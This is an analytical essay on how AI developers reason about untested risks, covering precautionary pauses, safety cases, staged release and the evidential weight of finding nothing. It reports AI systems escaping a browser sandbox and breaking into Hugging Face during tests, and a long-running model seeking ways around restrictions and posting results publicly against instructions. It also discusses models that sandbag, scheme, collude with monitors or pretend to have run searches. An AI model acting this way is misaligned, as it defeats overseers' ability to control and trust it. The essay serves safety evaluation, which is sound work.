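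OpenAI reported in the pacing statement of 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model over cybersecurity. But the two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI was reacting partly to harm that had already happened.

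The uncertainty about Astra lasted 25 days. By 1 September, OpenAI had seen the model escape a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer, and it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, which justified the early caution. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and now judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

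A short precaution suited cybersecurity because testers could show the model's ability directly by having it break into a test system. In biology, similar proof requires people to work in a laboratory for months. An untested category has no test to wait for, so a temporary safeguard has no obvious end date.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that labs, including OpenAI, might have to slow down again as AI takes over more research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

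### MIRI's stricter version

Some critics think even these policies assume far too much. Three of them, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster given the field's current understanding. Their essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews five developers' policies, in versions from late 2023 to early 2025. They found that the developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and assume the remaining risk is small enough to ignore.

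Collman and colleagues' best example is super-persuasion, an untested category of risk. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because it did not understand the capability well enough. The same policy called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk, and Collman and colleagues reply that super-persuasion is an obvious counterexample. A lack of understanding does not justify leaving persuasion out, though a well-supported claim that its chance of causing a catastrophe is below some stated percentage would.

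Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the total risk from its work, including dangers nobody has foreseen, and to halt if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They want the estimate to be a number, even if it is a guess. They accept that people would call the numbers wrong, and say this is largely the point, since others can challenge a published estimate more easily than an unstated assumption.

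The criticism is more convincing than the remedy. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, but NASA can test an engine by itself and learn from earlier flights. A developer has nothing comparable for super-persuasion, so whether its estimate stops or allows a release will depend on whether the person making it already expects disaster.

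Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, now requires an assessment of overall risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify that risk, but it doesn't require a probability.

### The case for counting only the added risk

The main objection to precaution is that one company's restraint may achieve little, or even do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company pauses and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore allows for marginal risk analysis, which means judging a company's models by how much they add to the risk that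 other developers' models unavoidably pose.

Karnofsky makes a related argument that rules should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", because burdensome rules with small benefits take safety staff away from more important work and turn people against safety in general. He also thinks that a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. But he can imagine a future in which pausing alone is the best option.

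The marginal argument lowers one term in the formula above, the share of damage prevented. If an attacker refused by one model can get the same help from a rival's model, a safeguard that would have prevented half the damage might prevent only 5%. At a probability of 1%, it is worth $5 million instead of $50 million. But the rival can do the same calculation, so each company may find its own safeguard hardly worth having, even though the two together would prevent half the damage.

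Both companies see this as a reason for common rules. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for labs to act together and for governments to change the incentives. Williams and Freund think Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation than it does.

The marginal argument is also weaker for some risks than for others. It makes sense for misuse, since an attacker can switch models. But if a company's model sabotages the company's own systems or undermines its safeguards, the existence of worse models elsewhere doesn't reduce the damage.

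Anthropic partly limits its own use of the marginal argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

### Choosing a safeguard without a threat model

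A developer that accepts the case for precaution still has to decide what to do. For Opus 4, Anthropic based that decision largely on its threat model. Biosecurity experts had told the company that most of the danger lay in help with long processes, over many exchanges. It could therefore ignore requests for single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, and concentrate on jailbreaks that work reliably across many questions. The threat model also made the safeguards easier to measure, because Anthropic could pay outsiders to try to get a set of forbidden answers past the classifiers. The company judged its safeguards against seven criteria, including threat modelling.

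The choice is much harder without a threat model. Suppose a developer wants to prevent its model from manipulating voters. If the danger is thousands of fake accounts posting short messages, limits on bulk use would help. If the danger is a chatbot that gradually changes the opinions of someone who talks to it every night, those limits would do nothing, and the developer would have to change how the model discusses politics. The developer could do both and still miss the way the harm would actually happen. It also could not estimate the share of damage prevented, which it needs to know to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. In the example above, with a 1% probability of harm, the $20 million safeguard has to prevent at least a fifth of the damage.

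One solution is to use safeguards that work against many threats at once. OpenAI's measures in August, such as isolating Astra from the internet and restricting the tools it could use, were mostly of this type. A developer can test such barriers by having people and other models try to break through them, even if it can't test what the model itself would do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented it. That is useful evidence, although by then OpenAI knew what the attack looked like. A barrier that stops every tester may also fail against a model that is better than the testers at breaking through.

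Barriers are less useful when the harm comes from ordinary use, since a chatbot can manipulate people through conversation alone. Withholding the model would protect the public from that harm, but it is the most expensive safeguard. It also leaves the risks inside the company, and OpenAI says those risks are growing as models become more capable.

Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Even a good threat model doesn't show how much protection is worthwhile. Karnofsky, who advised on the ASL-3 work, is still unsure whether making Anthropic's models resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks was worth all the effort.

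## The view that safety can be argued from indirect evidence

Under a precautionary approach, a developer can't lift a safeguard against an untested risk until somebody builds a test. Supporters of safety cases think the developer can make progress with what it already knows. It knows which tools the model has, how people will use the model, how earlier models behaved and often which skills are needed to cause the harm. Supporters want the developer to combine these facts into an argument, and to release the model if the argument is strong enough.

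The best reason to take this view seriously is that engineers in other dangerous industries have worked this way for decades. Nuclear operators argue that a reactor is safe from its design, tests of its parts and the record of similar plants, without causing a meltdown to check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They add that engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, and not just because it didn't crash in tests. On this view, an argument for safety is weaker without a test set but can still succeed.

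Writing the argument down is also useful in itself, because outsiders can then look for mistakes. A developer that is confident about a risk should be able to explain why. *Safety cases for frontier AI* accepts that someone might have good reasons for confidence that they can't put into a safety case, but treats this as hard to imagine in practice.

Safety cases have a long history and most practitioners think they work, but the same paper reports little empirical evidence that they do. Engineers in older industries also know more about how their systems fail than AI developers do. They can say what happens when a valve sticks, but nobody can give a comparable explanation of why a language model would deceive its overseers.

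### The four parts of a safety case

The 2024 proposal divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. An objective can also be a comparison, such as a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver.

The arguments break the objective into smaller claims and explain why the evidence supports them. A reviewer has to check that each claim is true and that together they would establish the objective.

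The evidence consists of observable facts. Test results count, but so do mathematical models, proofs, expert judgements and records of how the company manages risk.

The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also includes an allowance for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

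A developer can easily write objectives and a scope for an untested category. The arguments and evidence are harder, and no collection of indirect evidence is likely to support a figure like one in ten million. According to the paper, early cases will probably use broad, qualitative objectives instead, which are easier to meet partly because they are vague.

The burden of proof stays with the developer, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A developer who can't complete the argument is in roughly the same position as under the precautionary view.

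### Hazards that turn up during testing

A traditional safety case begins with a list of everything that could go wrong. AI developers can't complete such a list, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a "discovery-driven" pattern for this situation:

1. The developer makes a limited claim, that the model is safe for certain tasks, in a certain setting, under named controls.
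2. It shows that the controls, such as isolation and limits on use, are in force.
3. Testers search for hazards. When they find one, such as the model leaking its hidden instructions, the developer works out the cause and fixes it.
4. The developer measures the hazard again and shows that its rate is now below a set limit, with a stated level of confidence.
5. It records the search as evidence and keeps monitoring for signs that it should reopen the case.

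Because step 4 is a test, the pattern turns an untested risk into a tested one, but only after somebody has produced an example of the harm. This works for leaked instructions, which testers can find by trying. It works less well for a model that undermines its safeguards, because the model might behave well whenever people are watching, in which case step 3 would never produce anything to fix.

The developer would have to rely on the failed search. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) holds that trusting a failed search requires a separate argument, for example that the searchers were capable and had good incentives to succeed.

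### Four indirect arguments

A developer that has found no example of the harm can still argue that the model lacks a skill the harm requires. For example, a developer that can't test whether a model would sabotage its overseers over several weeks may be able to test whether the model can follow any plan for that long. If the model loses track of the plan after an hour, it seems unable to carry out weeks of sabotage.

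This argument fails if the harm doesn't require the skill. The developer has to think of every route to the harm, and an AI may take one that no person would, such as trying thousands of configurations without understanding any of them. The argument also fails if users can use better tools to make up for the missing skill. It gets weaker with each generation of models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that it will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth that OpenAI's agent showed in the Hugging Face break-in.

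It is easier to argue that a model is safe because it resembles an earlier one. Lee and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool with the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. If only the interface has changed, the old tool's record is good evidence about the new one. The argument depends on whether the two systems are alike in whatever matters to the harm, whether people use them in similar ways, and whether the harm would have shown up in the old record. For example, a developer that never looked for manipulation will have a clean record on it whether or not any occurred.

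Small increases in risk can add up across models even when every comparison is honest. If each of ten successive models is 5% riskier than the last, each looks about as safe as the one before it, but the tenth is 63% riskier than the original model with the clean record. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the original, although it then becomes harder to defend the claim that the two are similar.

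A model may also lack the means to do harm under its conditions of use. An agent with no connection to the outside world can't send stolen data there. This is the most attractive of the four arguments for an untested tendency, because the developer doesn't need to know how the model would behave. But the developer does need to know every way the model could reach the outside world, and to keep the conditions the same after release. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that a customer who buys a model doesn't get the developer's oversight, so an argument that holds in the laboratory may not hold for the product. The argument is also of little use when a model can do the harm through conversation alone.

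Finally, a developer can argue that its model adds little to the risk that existing tools already pose. Anthropic's marginal risk analysis is one version of this argument. The comparison requires an existing tool that people could use for the same harm and whose risk is known, but in an untested category nobody has measured the risk of either the tool or the model.

Lee and colleagues suggest using stand-in measures, but their case study shows the problem with them. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of contract bids with an AI model. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the team measured consistency on 200 synthetic bids. Two people disagreed at a rate of 3.0%, and a person and the AI at 2.8%. If these are shares of the bids, the difference is less than half a bid. An AI clearly less consistent than a second person would also have met the 5% limit. Consistency doesn't show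 accuracy either, since an AI could agree with a biased reviewer every time.

The total risk can also be large even when the model adds little to it. The argument may justify a release when dangerous tools are already available, but it can't support a claim that the model is safe.

### The evidence OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a developer might use such evidence in practice. OpenAI lists the sources it draws on besides evaluations of the model:

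- outside research, data and reviews of the literature
- market analyses
- consultation with experts inside and outside the company
- insights from other models already in use
- monitoring after release
- investigations of serious incidents, where there have been any

When a model is about to launch, the last three are mainly evidence from resemblance, because the new model has no public record yet. This matters most for manipulation, which OpenAI leaves largely to monitoring. Until people have used the new model for some time, monitoring can show only what earlier models did.

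OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, but doesn't explain how to weigh, for example, a market analysis against an expert's warning. It does promise to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to include foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions are similar to the scope of a safety case. For an untested risk, they could be the most useful part of the documentation, because they would show which discovery should make the company reconsider.

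Resemblance also has a formal role. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its official risk reports on its most capable models. It may skip an update if it considers a model "similarly safe or safer", a term from the EU's Code of Practice. For a risk category with no test, that judgement would have to rest on indirect evidence.

### A tree of claims for a long-running agent

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote a draft safety case for a fictional robot manufacturer whose coding agent might write code that injures someone. They start with a limit on the total risk and divide it among the ways harm could happen. The same division works for an agent that spends days repairing a client's software and might break into another company's systems when it gets stuck:

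- Over three months, the chance that the agent does more than $10 million of damage to outsiders is below 1 in 10,000.
  - Through deliberate misuse by a person: below 1 in 20,000.
  - Without misuse: below 1 in 20,000.
    - Through a mistake: below 1 in 40,000.
    - Through the agent secretly using forbidden means: below 1 in 40,000.
      - The agent lacks the skill to break into a defended system.
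      - The agent can't reach outside systems from where it runs.
      - A monitor would notice an attempt and stop it in time.

The numbered risks add up, because any one of them could cause the damage. But the agent succeeds only if all three claims at the bottom are false.

The tree makes the untested category easier to handle. Nobody can test whether the agent would secretly use forbidden means during real work, but the developer can give it hacking exercises, pay people to attack the barriers, and stage break-in attempts to see whether the monitor reacts. If the three claims are independent and each has at most a 2.9% chance of being false, which sounds achievable, the branch meets its limit of 1 in 40,000 even if the agent always tries to break in.

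The numbers can make a case look more finished than it is. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they did not derive their 1 in 10,000 target from anything, and they mark much of the evidence as still "to be gathered". They also assign the whole allowance for scheming (secretly pursuing aims the company didn't intend) to harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks the company's own systems. They say they have not yet settled that split. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on recording the doubts that could defeat a safety case, warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

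### Why another argument may add little

The calculation for the three claims is correct only if they are independent. Suppose a developer has two arguments for safety, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

Now suppose both arguments rest on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that both fail if it is. Each argument is still wrong 10% of the time, so when the assumption holds, each must have about a 5.3% chance of being wrong for some other reason. The chance that both are wrong is:

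0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The result is about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent arguments. Nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption, so a third argument that relies on the same assumption would barely lower it.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all are wrong, if independent | Chance that all are wrong, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
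| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The developer would do better to investigate the assumption. Halving its chance of being false would lower the figure for two arguments from 5.3% to about 2.8%, with everything else unchanged.

In the agent's tree, the most worrying shared assumption is that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real work. An agent that hides its abilities could do badly in the hacking exercises, leave a gap in the barriers unused, and make only clumsy attempts that the monitor catches. All three claims would then look true. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, the chance that all three claims are false is at least 40 times too high, and the developer can no longer show that the branch meets its limit.

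Developers don't always identify such assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework at 50% on this point because its developer acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not specify exactly which ones. The assessment suggests that relying on automated monitoring might require assuming, among other things, that the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and that the model and its monitor don't collude.

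### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and who is watching it, to cause such harm. The company's tests suggested that the model did not have both.

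Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. As Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they could not establish several basic facts:

- whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release, or had written it only as research
- how much damage counted as "severe harm"
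- whether the case covered only the bare model, or also the tools and memory that people might add
- whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks let a harmful change through without anyone hiding it.

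CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents show that a single change can cause enormous damage without much skill at concealment, and a scheming model might need only to make its sabotage look like an ordinary mistake. But both were accidents, so they don't show how hard deliberate sabotage would be.

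Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks. The reviewers found only weak support for the more important claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, and the stealth tests were not fully independent of each other, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have.

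This is a real example of the shared-assumption problem. The company needed to be right about only one of the two abilities, since lacking either would have been enough for safety. But it tested both with the same kind of stand-in task, so a model that hid its abilities could have deliberately failed both sets.

The reviewers judged Google DeepMind's case by the standard for a release decision, which may be stricter than the case's purpose required, and they had little contact with the company. They praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. But Google DeepMind had tests of the two abilities it considered necessary, and a developer without such tests would find it even harder to persuade a reviewer.

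### Whether companies will make strong cases

The most practical objection is that companies won't produce good safety cases when they matter most. In a high-assurance case, a company would have to give outsiders evidence they can check that the chance of a catastrophe is very small. Suppose favourable evidence brings the chance that a powerful model is scheming down to 2%, and the company wants the risk of a scheming model causing a catastrophe to be below 0.1%. Its safeguards would have to stop more than 19 out of 20 scheming models, and the company would need convincing evidence that they would. It would also have to show that a hostile government couldn't steal the model.

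Gathering that evidence might take years, and a company would probably release the model without a strong case rather than risk falling behind its competitors. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause is consistent with this prediction. If the prediction is right, researchers who build tests only to complete a safety case may be wasting their time, because a bad result wouldn't change the decision to release. They might do more good by looking for clear evidence of danger that could persuade governments and other companies.

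Researchers who develop safety cases accept part of this. AISI acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. It still sketches partial cases, because a detailed sketch shows which evidence is missing and gives critics something specific to criticize.

Feakins and colleagues respond to a related criticism, that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout a system's development. In their view, the criticism applies to what engineers call "paper safety", where a company finishes a system and then writes a document to justify it. They think much work on AI safety cases risks this mistake because it focuses on the decision to release.

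Their remedy includes a hazard log, a running record of each known danger. The developer would also document what it had done about each one, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This would be useful for an untested category even if nobody could complete a safety case, because a particular person would have to accept the risk in writing.

These replies make a good argument for writing safety cases, but they don't show that a company would delay a release because its case was weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends that developers commit to withholding future models until a case has passed internal review, but the reviewers would work for the company that wants to release the model.

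## The view that release in stages will reveal what tests missed

A developer can review its safety argument for months and still not know what people will do with the model. Supporters of staged release want the developer to watch what a few users do with it and correct what goes wrong before giving more people access.

This view is most persuasive when a test is missing because nobody has seen the behaviour yet. Real use may supply the example of harm that the discovery-driven pattern depends on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which staff began using a model that could work alone for very long periods and it did things that the company's evaluations had not captured. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

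OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure because it used situations OpenAI already knew about, but the company did gain tests for a problem that its earlier tests hadn't covered.

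The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes an older example from medicine, a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

### Small steps and time to adapt

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore treated early systems with far more caution than their abilities called for, and at first withheld its 2019 model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually better systems, and thinks developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It argues that if progress is gradual in this way, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument depends on the steps being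 small, and OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

Gradual release also gives other people time to prepare. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour many kinds of defence, of which aligning the models is only one. A society that recovers quickly from harm can better withstand a developer's mistakes about untested risks.

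Developers can help by giving a new model to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice as a game between a defender and an attacker who stays one generation of AI behind during the head start. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated draws, depending on the models. The result fits cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair software. They have no similar way to protect voters from manipulation. The head start also disappears if a rival releases an equally good model.

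People may also use the extra time to become more dependent on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that US operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI, which could show whether it has used the extra time well.

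### From internal use to rollback

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into contained research, closely monitored internal use, and external release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail on the later steps for ChatGPT, including an opt-in trial that the company planned to add for some launches. Together they suggest a sequence like this:

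| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff work with the model under monitoring | Problems that affect people unlike the staff |
| Opt-in trial | Volunteers try the model and report what they notice | Harms that enthusiasts don't mind or don't see |
| Small comparison test | A few users get the new model, and the developer compares their ratings and habits with other users' | Anything the chosen measures don't track |
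| Wider release | The developer gives access to a growing share of users | Harms that take longer to appear than the stage lasts |
| Monitoring | People and programs look for trouble in real use | Harms that nobody told them to look for |
| Rollback | The developer returns users to the earlier model | Damage already done |

The developer also needs a rule for moving from one stage to the next. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's account of its philosophy tipped it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The objection is particularly serious for an untested category, because without a test to produce such evidence, the model would advance by default. A developer can partly answer it by writing down in advance which observations would stop the release. After the flattery episode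 of 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches if rough measures or testers' impressions indicated bad behaviour, even when user ratings looked good.

### What a small trial can detect

Suppose a model causes a certain harm once in every 100,000 conversations, and the developer runs a trial of 10,000 conversations. The chance that the harm occurs at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

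The trial will therefore probably not reveal the harm. If people have 10 million conversations with the model on the first day of its release, the harm will occur about 100 times that day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once beforehand, the developer would need a trial of about 300,000 conversations.

A company with many users can easily run a trial that large, but the trial itself does harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A trial on 1% of them would involve five million people, and if each had one conversation, the harm would occur about 50 times.

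Forecasting can extend the results of a small trial to wider use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many questions, even when it usually refused. They then used the riskiest questions in a small sample to predict the risk in a much larger one. When they predicted the risk for 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is harmful, such as checking whether it contains instructions for making chlorine gas, and developers often lack such a rule for an untested category of risk.

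### When reviewers miss most of the cases

The calculation for the trial also assumes that someone reads every conversation and recognises every case of the harm. If nobody has defined the harm, reviewers will probably overlook most cases. The table below shows what happens if they recognise only one case in 20.

| Conversations | Average number of cases | Chance that at least one occurs | Chance that reviewers recognise at least one |
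|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 10 million | 100 | almost 100% | 99% |

If a harm occurs in 100 of a model's 10 million daily conversations and reviewers read only a random 1%, they will come across about one case a day. If they recognise one case in 20, they will find one about every 20 days, by which time the harm has occurred about 2,000 times. One strange conversation may not convince anyone that there is a pattern. If it takes ten, the developer will need about 200 days, and the harm will have occurred about 20,000 times. Complaints can shorten this considerably by leading reviewers to the right conversations, if users notice the harm.

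Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did a similar calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. After its release, they searched about 700,000 samples of its public use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Assuming that the search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, they could be 95% confident only of catching kinds that occurred in at least about three samples per 100,000. A kind that occurs once in 100,000 samples would appear about seven times on average, and would have only a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times. If the search recognised only one case in 20, a kind would have to occur about once in 1,750 samples for them to be equally confident of catching it.

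Williams and colleagues also propose a way to get some of the benefits of a trial without exposing anyone to the model. They take real conversations with an older model and have the new one write the next reply, which no user sees. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. It did much worse on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask for once a model has new abilities.

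### What a slower release saves

A slower release doesn't always reduce the number of people harmed before the developer notices. Suppose reviewers read every conversation but recognise only one case of harm in 20. If they need ten recognised cases to identify the problem, about 200 cases will occur first, however quickly the developer expands access.

Release in stages prevents cases after the problem is noticed, while the developer works out what to do. If that takes three days, another 300 cases occur when everyone has the model, but only three when 1% of users have it. The difference is greater for harms that take time to show. If they take a month, about 3,000 cases build up at full release and about 30 at 1%.

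At 1% of users, however, the model would cause one case a day, and reviewers would need 200 days to see enough of them. Few companies would wait that long. The rest would probably expand access before anyone detected the harm, and lose most of the benefit of starting small.

### Harms that a developer can correct after release

Correction after release works best when people can see the harm, the first cases are mild, and the developer can undo the damage.

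Manipulation often fails the first condition, because someone skilfully persuaded by a chatbot may believe he changed his own mind. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes the same point about discrimination. Use after release can reveal biases that tests missed, but the people affected may not immediately realise that they were treated unfairly. User ratings can even be misleading, as they were before OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT, which users in the small comparison test liked. Monitoring may also miss a model that undermines its own safeguards.

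The first cases of harm can serve as a warning if they are mild. A chatbot that gives poor financial advice will probably lose some people a little money before it ruins anyone, but the first sign that a model has helped someone make a biological weapon could be an epidemic. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It may test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the AI has developed. A developer can still proceed in stages under such a plan, but may have to stop before giving the public access.

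Rollback returns users to the old model but does not reverse what the new one did. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the flattering update, and the withdrawal could not undo what people had already done on its advice. Autonomous replication, one of OpenAI's Research Categories, is an extreme case, because withdrawing a model from the company's servers would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

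### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Once they do, they can't recall the copies, force users to install a correction, or monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Developers can still release a model in stages before they publish its weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends this for models that generate video, which people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. A developer can first run a beta test, or let customers retrain the model through a service it controls. The developer can watch for misuse and, for example, remove an ability from the model before anyone can download it.

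Holding a trial first is much better than publishing the weights immediately, but the conditions of the trial end when it does. People who intend to misuse the model have good reason to wait until nobody is monitoring its use. If the trial missed a harm, the developer can't withdraw the weights and can only improve the next model. It therefore needs stronger evidence before publishing the weights than before a release it can reverse.

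### Harm during internal testing

A model can harm the public before its developer releases it, and staged release does not account for this. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, so a careful schedule for giving customers access would not have prevented it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for those tests to measure their full abilities.

Internal use can have permanent effects too. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 once posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but outsiders had already copied the method into their own work. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model faster. If the post had contained a password or a dangerous recipe, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

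Supporters can respond by starting the stages earlier, with strong isolation during training and tests, followed by limited use among staff. The developer then has to trust that isolation before it has watched the model do any real work. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. They would have no evidence from users at that point, so they would have to rely on the tests they have, and on indirect arguments where they have none.

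## How much a search that finds nothing can prove

Developers that have no test for a risk often report that they looked for it and found nothing. For example, staff may have used the model for six weeks without trouble, or reviewers may have read thousands of conversations and seen no manipulation. Finding nothing supports a safety claim only if the same search would probably have found a problem in a dangerous model.

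### When absence of evidence counts

The weight of a null result depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of finding nothing if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is safe

When a search finds nothing, the new odds that a model is dangerous are the old odds multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the chance that the search would find nothing in a dangerous model, divided by the chance that it would find nothing in a safe one. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. If the search would find nothing in half of dangerous models and in all safe ones, the ratio is 0.5. The odds of danger then fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

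When nobody runs a test, the ratio is 1, because a developer that doesn't look will find nothing whether the model is dangerous or safe. The belief should stay at 20%. A developer that writes "we have no evidence that the model can do this" about an untested category gives readers no reason to lower their estimate of the risk. The developer may have other grounds for confidence, but it has to state them.

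If finding harm would make danger more likely, then failing to find it must make danger at least slightly less likely. The change is tiny when the search was unlikely to find harm even if it was there. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true, and should be read charitably as meaning that absence of evidence is usually only weak evidence of absence.

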